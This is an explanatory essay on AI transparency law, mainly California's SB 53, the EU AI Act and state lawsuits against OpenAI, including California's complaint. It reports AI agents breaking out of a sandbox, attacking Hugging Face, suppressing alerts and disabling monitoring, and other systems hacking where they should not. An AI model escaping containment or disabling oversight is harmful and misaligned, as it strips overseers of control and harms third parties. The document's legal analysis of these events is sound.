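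A developer can meet the transparency report requirement by publishing the information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Developers once published these cards voluntarily, but leaving a required summary out of a card used this way can now break the law.

Developers may redact a report on grounds that include trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, according to ZwillGen, another law firm. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The attorney general can later demand that information and compare it with what the company published, though keeping it on file does little for readers.

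The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to that office, generally within 15 days. According to Mayer Brown (2025), these incidents include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model using deception to subvert its developer's monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The report must contain "a short and plain statement" of the incident, the same phrase federal Rule 8 uses for complaints.

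According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm. The change may matter a good deal, because a loss of control that injures nobody does not meet the loss-of-control definition. The attorney general later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had told him it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those events might still qualify as deception. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly incident reports, but these will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers will seldom be able to use them to check a particular card.

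### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements "made in good faith" that were "reasonable under the circumstances", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

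The exception applies only if the developer acted both in good faith and reasonably. An executive who honestly believed a model was harmless, without asking whether anyone had tested it, would have acted in good faith but probably not reasonably. The reasonableness requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to a duty to investigate. The text does not specify who must prove these conditions, but California courts usually place that burden on the party that relies on an exception.

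However, reasonableness matters only once someone has shown that a statement was false or misleading. A developer that guesses correctly has not broken the ban, but the same guess in an advertisement would be unlawful from the start under the FTC's substantiation rule.

Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 was below its CB-2 threshold would probably survive a challenge under SB 53. The ban covers the conclusion because it concerns catastrophic risk. But outside reviewers thought the conclusion was probably correct, and Anthropic let them publish their reservations, which would help the company argue that the claim was reasonable. The invented sentence "Red-teamers found no serious vulnerability" would be harder to defend, because a court could find it misleading for leaving out the attack that worked in 2 of 10 attempts.

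The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly analysis. Even the maximum is roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimated a single audit would cost at the second of their four levels. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones are subject to the ban but not to this penalty. Only the attorney general can sue to recover it, so a customer who relied on a false card would have to sue under another law.

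*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated product may fall outside it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

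### No required strength of evidence

SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessments but doesn't specify how good they must be. A developer could run one short multiple-choice test, report the result accurately, conclude that the risk is low and still comply, as long as its framework required nothing more. The statute does not set a minimum number of attempts or require human baselines, confidence intervals or a falsification condition. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in these reports.

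SB 53 does not specify how certain a company must be that its model won't help someone make a weapon. Legislators were familiar with standards of proof, and set two in the law's whistleblower provisions. An employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that a protected report contributed to her punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

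This choice is defensible because testing methods change within months, and a statute that fixed a test in 2025 might now require developers to run a saturated one. Legislators could still have required developers to disclose how strong their evidence is without prescribing how strong it must be. For example, they could have required every summary to include the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and the result that would have changed the conclusion, a rule that would not go out of date when models improved.

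The state can also penalize a large developer for breaking the framework it wrote for itself, so precise promises are riskier than vague ones. The developer can change its framework without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have forced courts to decide how much risk was acceptable, and therefore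 how much evidence was enough. The governor negotiated a text much closer to California's, which has no such rule.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. An audit can catch a false card that nobody outside the company would otherwise detect, but only if the auditor sees the test logs as well as the finished documents.

The European Union has the most demanding evidence requirements. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls in this category. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Providers that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" on each such model, normally before releasing it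 in the EU.

Several requirements for the Model Report match what this reference has recommended for cards. The provider must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. Its tests must be rigorous enough to support conclusions beyond the tests themselves, and others must in principle be able to reproduce them. Elicitation must match what realistic attackers could achieve and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The code also calls for independent external evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for providers that cannot find qualified evaluators.

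| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act with the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader of the full account | The public, subject to redactions | The AI Office |
| Evidence of safety | Summaries of whatever assessments the framework calls for | State-of-the-art evaluation and a justification for accepting the risk |
| Conditions that would undo the conclusion | Not required | Required in the Model Report |
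| Can officials test the model? | The act gives them no such power | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider that gives it misleading information in response to a formal request. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million.

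Model Reports are confidential, which is a weakness for readers. Signatories publish summaries only when, and to the extent that, doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore receive a falsification condition that the public card omits. Signing is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A provider that does not sign must still comply with the act but can propose its own way of demonstrating compliance.

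### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent dispute under SB 53 came six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating it when releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, but the Midas Project alleged that the company did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

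OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". If the state accused OpenAI under SB 53 of misleading people about its compliance, a sincere and reasonable reading of an unclear passage would be a good defence. But the law separately penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its framework, and the good-faith exception covers only statements, so on that charge a court would have to decide what the passage required.

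A developer should not benefit from its own unclear drafting. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same here would give developers a reason to write clearer frameworks. The counter-argument is that a framework is not a contract, and courts are reluctant to penalize a company that had no fair warning of what the law required. The dispute also shows how a published commitment can help outsiders. The Midas Project had no power to demand records or seek the penalty, but it could compare OpenAI's framework with what the company disclosed about a release.

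### Florida's case against ChatGPT

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleged that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence, and that OpenAI falsely assured users the product was safe and played down its dangerous errors.

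Florida's case fits consumer law much better than a dispute about weapons would, because it concerns ordinary users of a product. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child cares whether it is safe for that child. SB 53 would not cover most of these statements even if a developer had made them in California, because the alleged injuries did not occur in a single catastrophic incident.

Florida wants much more than corrections to OpenAI's statements. EPIC, a privacy organisation, reports that the state is asking the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance and to restrict OpenAI's collection of data from minors. OpenAI later defended itself against a group of state lawsuits over ChatGPT by saying that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model. By November, at least eight states had filed such lawsuits.

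### California's complaint

California sued over conduct before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A public-interest law nonprofit sued on 29 September, arguing that OpenAI knew the agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). California Attorney General Rob Bonta followed on 16 November with his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

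In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public about its safeguards. The state pleads its facts on information and belief. The table lists OpenAI's main assurances, as the state describes them, alongside the state's evidence.

| OpenAI's alleged assurance | What California sets against it |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
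| It monitored its models robustly | It did not follow its own internal policies, including the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for |
| Its test environments, or sandboxes, were strong enough to contain the models | Agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days; OpenAI admitted losing control over 80 times |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately omitted or removed protections during experiments and training |

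The claim of constant oversight is the state's best target because records can contradict it. For example, logs might show alerts that nobody read or long periods when nobody was watching. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The claim of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to disprove, since OpenAI can argue about what was appropriate for an experiment.

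Timing could weaken some of the evidence, because a sandbox's failure doesn't necessarily make an earlier description of it dishonest. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This suggests that the monitoring was weak, but the state would still need to show when it was weak and what OpenAI was telling people at the time.

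Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The state says it cannot tell, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

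### Why the case does not rest on SB 53

The caption of California's complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, not SB 53. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law. The state also wants an injunction and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

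The older law has advantages for the state. It prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company meant no harm. It has no general exception for reasonable good-faith statements. The state also does not have to prove that a statement concerned a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, which might be difficult for an attack that killed nobody. Because a practice can be "unlawful" if it violates another statute, the state could still rely on a violation of SB 53 without bringing a separate claim under it.

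Small penalties can also add up. In a 2022 decision on misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If a million people read a misleading sentence on a website, a court could count one violation or many.

OpenAI may argue that statements about its research are not commercial speech. The state would be helped by *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which California's highest court held that Nike's statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, even those made outside advertisements, in press releases and letters. A developer's account of how it tests its models looks similar. But the court split four to three, and the parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

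California could win without the court deciding how much evidence a card needs, because the assurances in the table concern how OpenAI ran its tests, not their results. For example, a court could find that nobody was watching the agents without considering how many failed attempts would rule out a capability.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected, in a statement carried by KPBS, that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers had found. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their systems hacked into places they should not have, which supports OpenAI's complaint about selective enforcement and perhaps its argument that such behaviour is difficult to prevent. Those reports do little to rebut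 the charge of deception, because a company that knew the problem was common had more reason to be careful about promising constant oversight. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Other officials are investigating. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of 15 states seeking answers about the July breach. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand the test records behind a claim, but an inquiry can close without a public finding, so its existence is not evidence that a developer misled anyone.

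### Does liability teach developers to say less?

Suppose a safety researcher wants to write in a card that there is perhaps a 3% chance the model could help with a catastrophic attack. A cautious lawyer would advise deleting the sentence, because plaintiffs could cite it in a lawsuit if something went wrong, while leaving it out probably wouldn't hurt the company. A law against false statements could therefore leave readers with fewer honest estimates, particularly alarming ones.

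The objection holds for anything a developer may lawfully omit. California's complaint illustrates the problem, because the most specific of OpenAI's alleged assurances is also the easiest to test against the records. California also uses OpenAI's disclosures against the company, including its report on agents that disabled monitoring. Another developer might conclude that it should investigate less, or publish less of what it finds.

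Mandatory content partly removes the option of staying silent. Under SB 53, a large developer that says nothing about its risk assessments has not published a compliant report and can face the same maximum penalty as one that lies. But a summary with little detail is enough to comply, and it need cover only the assessments carried out under the developer's own framework. The objection that developers will say less is therefore partly an argument for requiring more disclosure. If the law required them to report the number of attempts, the worst result and the conditions tested, a lawyer could no longer recommend leaving these out.

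Courts may limit such requirements. Sokhansanj discusses xAI's lawsuit against another California law, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and forces the company to reveal trade secrets. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social-media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because the reports would express opinions on contested subjects. Courts have been more willing to uphold duties to disclose plain facts about a product. A law requiring developers to report the number of trials would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge than one requiring them to state how dangerous they think their models are.

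A safe harbour could protect the more speculative statements. SB 53's good-faith exception already protects some of them, since an honest 3% estimate backed by reasons should count as reasonable even if the true figure is 10%. But that protection is uncertain, because a court decides what was reasonable only after someone has sued. American securities law offers a firmer safe harbour for predictions that come with "meaningful cautionary statements", and companies have responded with pages of standard warnings. A safe harbour for cards would work better if it covered only developers who made specified disclosures, such as the adverse results they knew about and what would change their minds.

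Developers do not appear to have generally stopped disclosing risks since January 2026. Anthropic raised its published estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI declared one model "Critical" in cybersecurity and another "High" for AI self-improvement, although a lawyer worried about liability would have tried to remove such statements.

Some evidence points the other way. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test material in its training data, and OpenAI still states its most important safety conclusion as a belief, without giving a level of risk. Neither fact shows that the law was responsible. Developers also had other reasons to disclose more in 2026, including serious incidents that outsiders had already discovered. Nearly all of these cards came out before California sued, so developers wrote them without knowing how a state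 would use their assurances in court.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, so for now it gives developers little reason either to keep quiet or to tell the truth. Lawsuits under older consumer laws give them a stronger reason for either, but those laws mostly punish misleading statements and don't list what a card must include. Raising the penalties without requiring more content would strengthen the lawyer's case for deleting the 3% estimate. A legislature that wants cards to be both candid and accurate should first expand the facts they must include, then increase the penalty for omitting or falsifying them.
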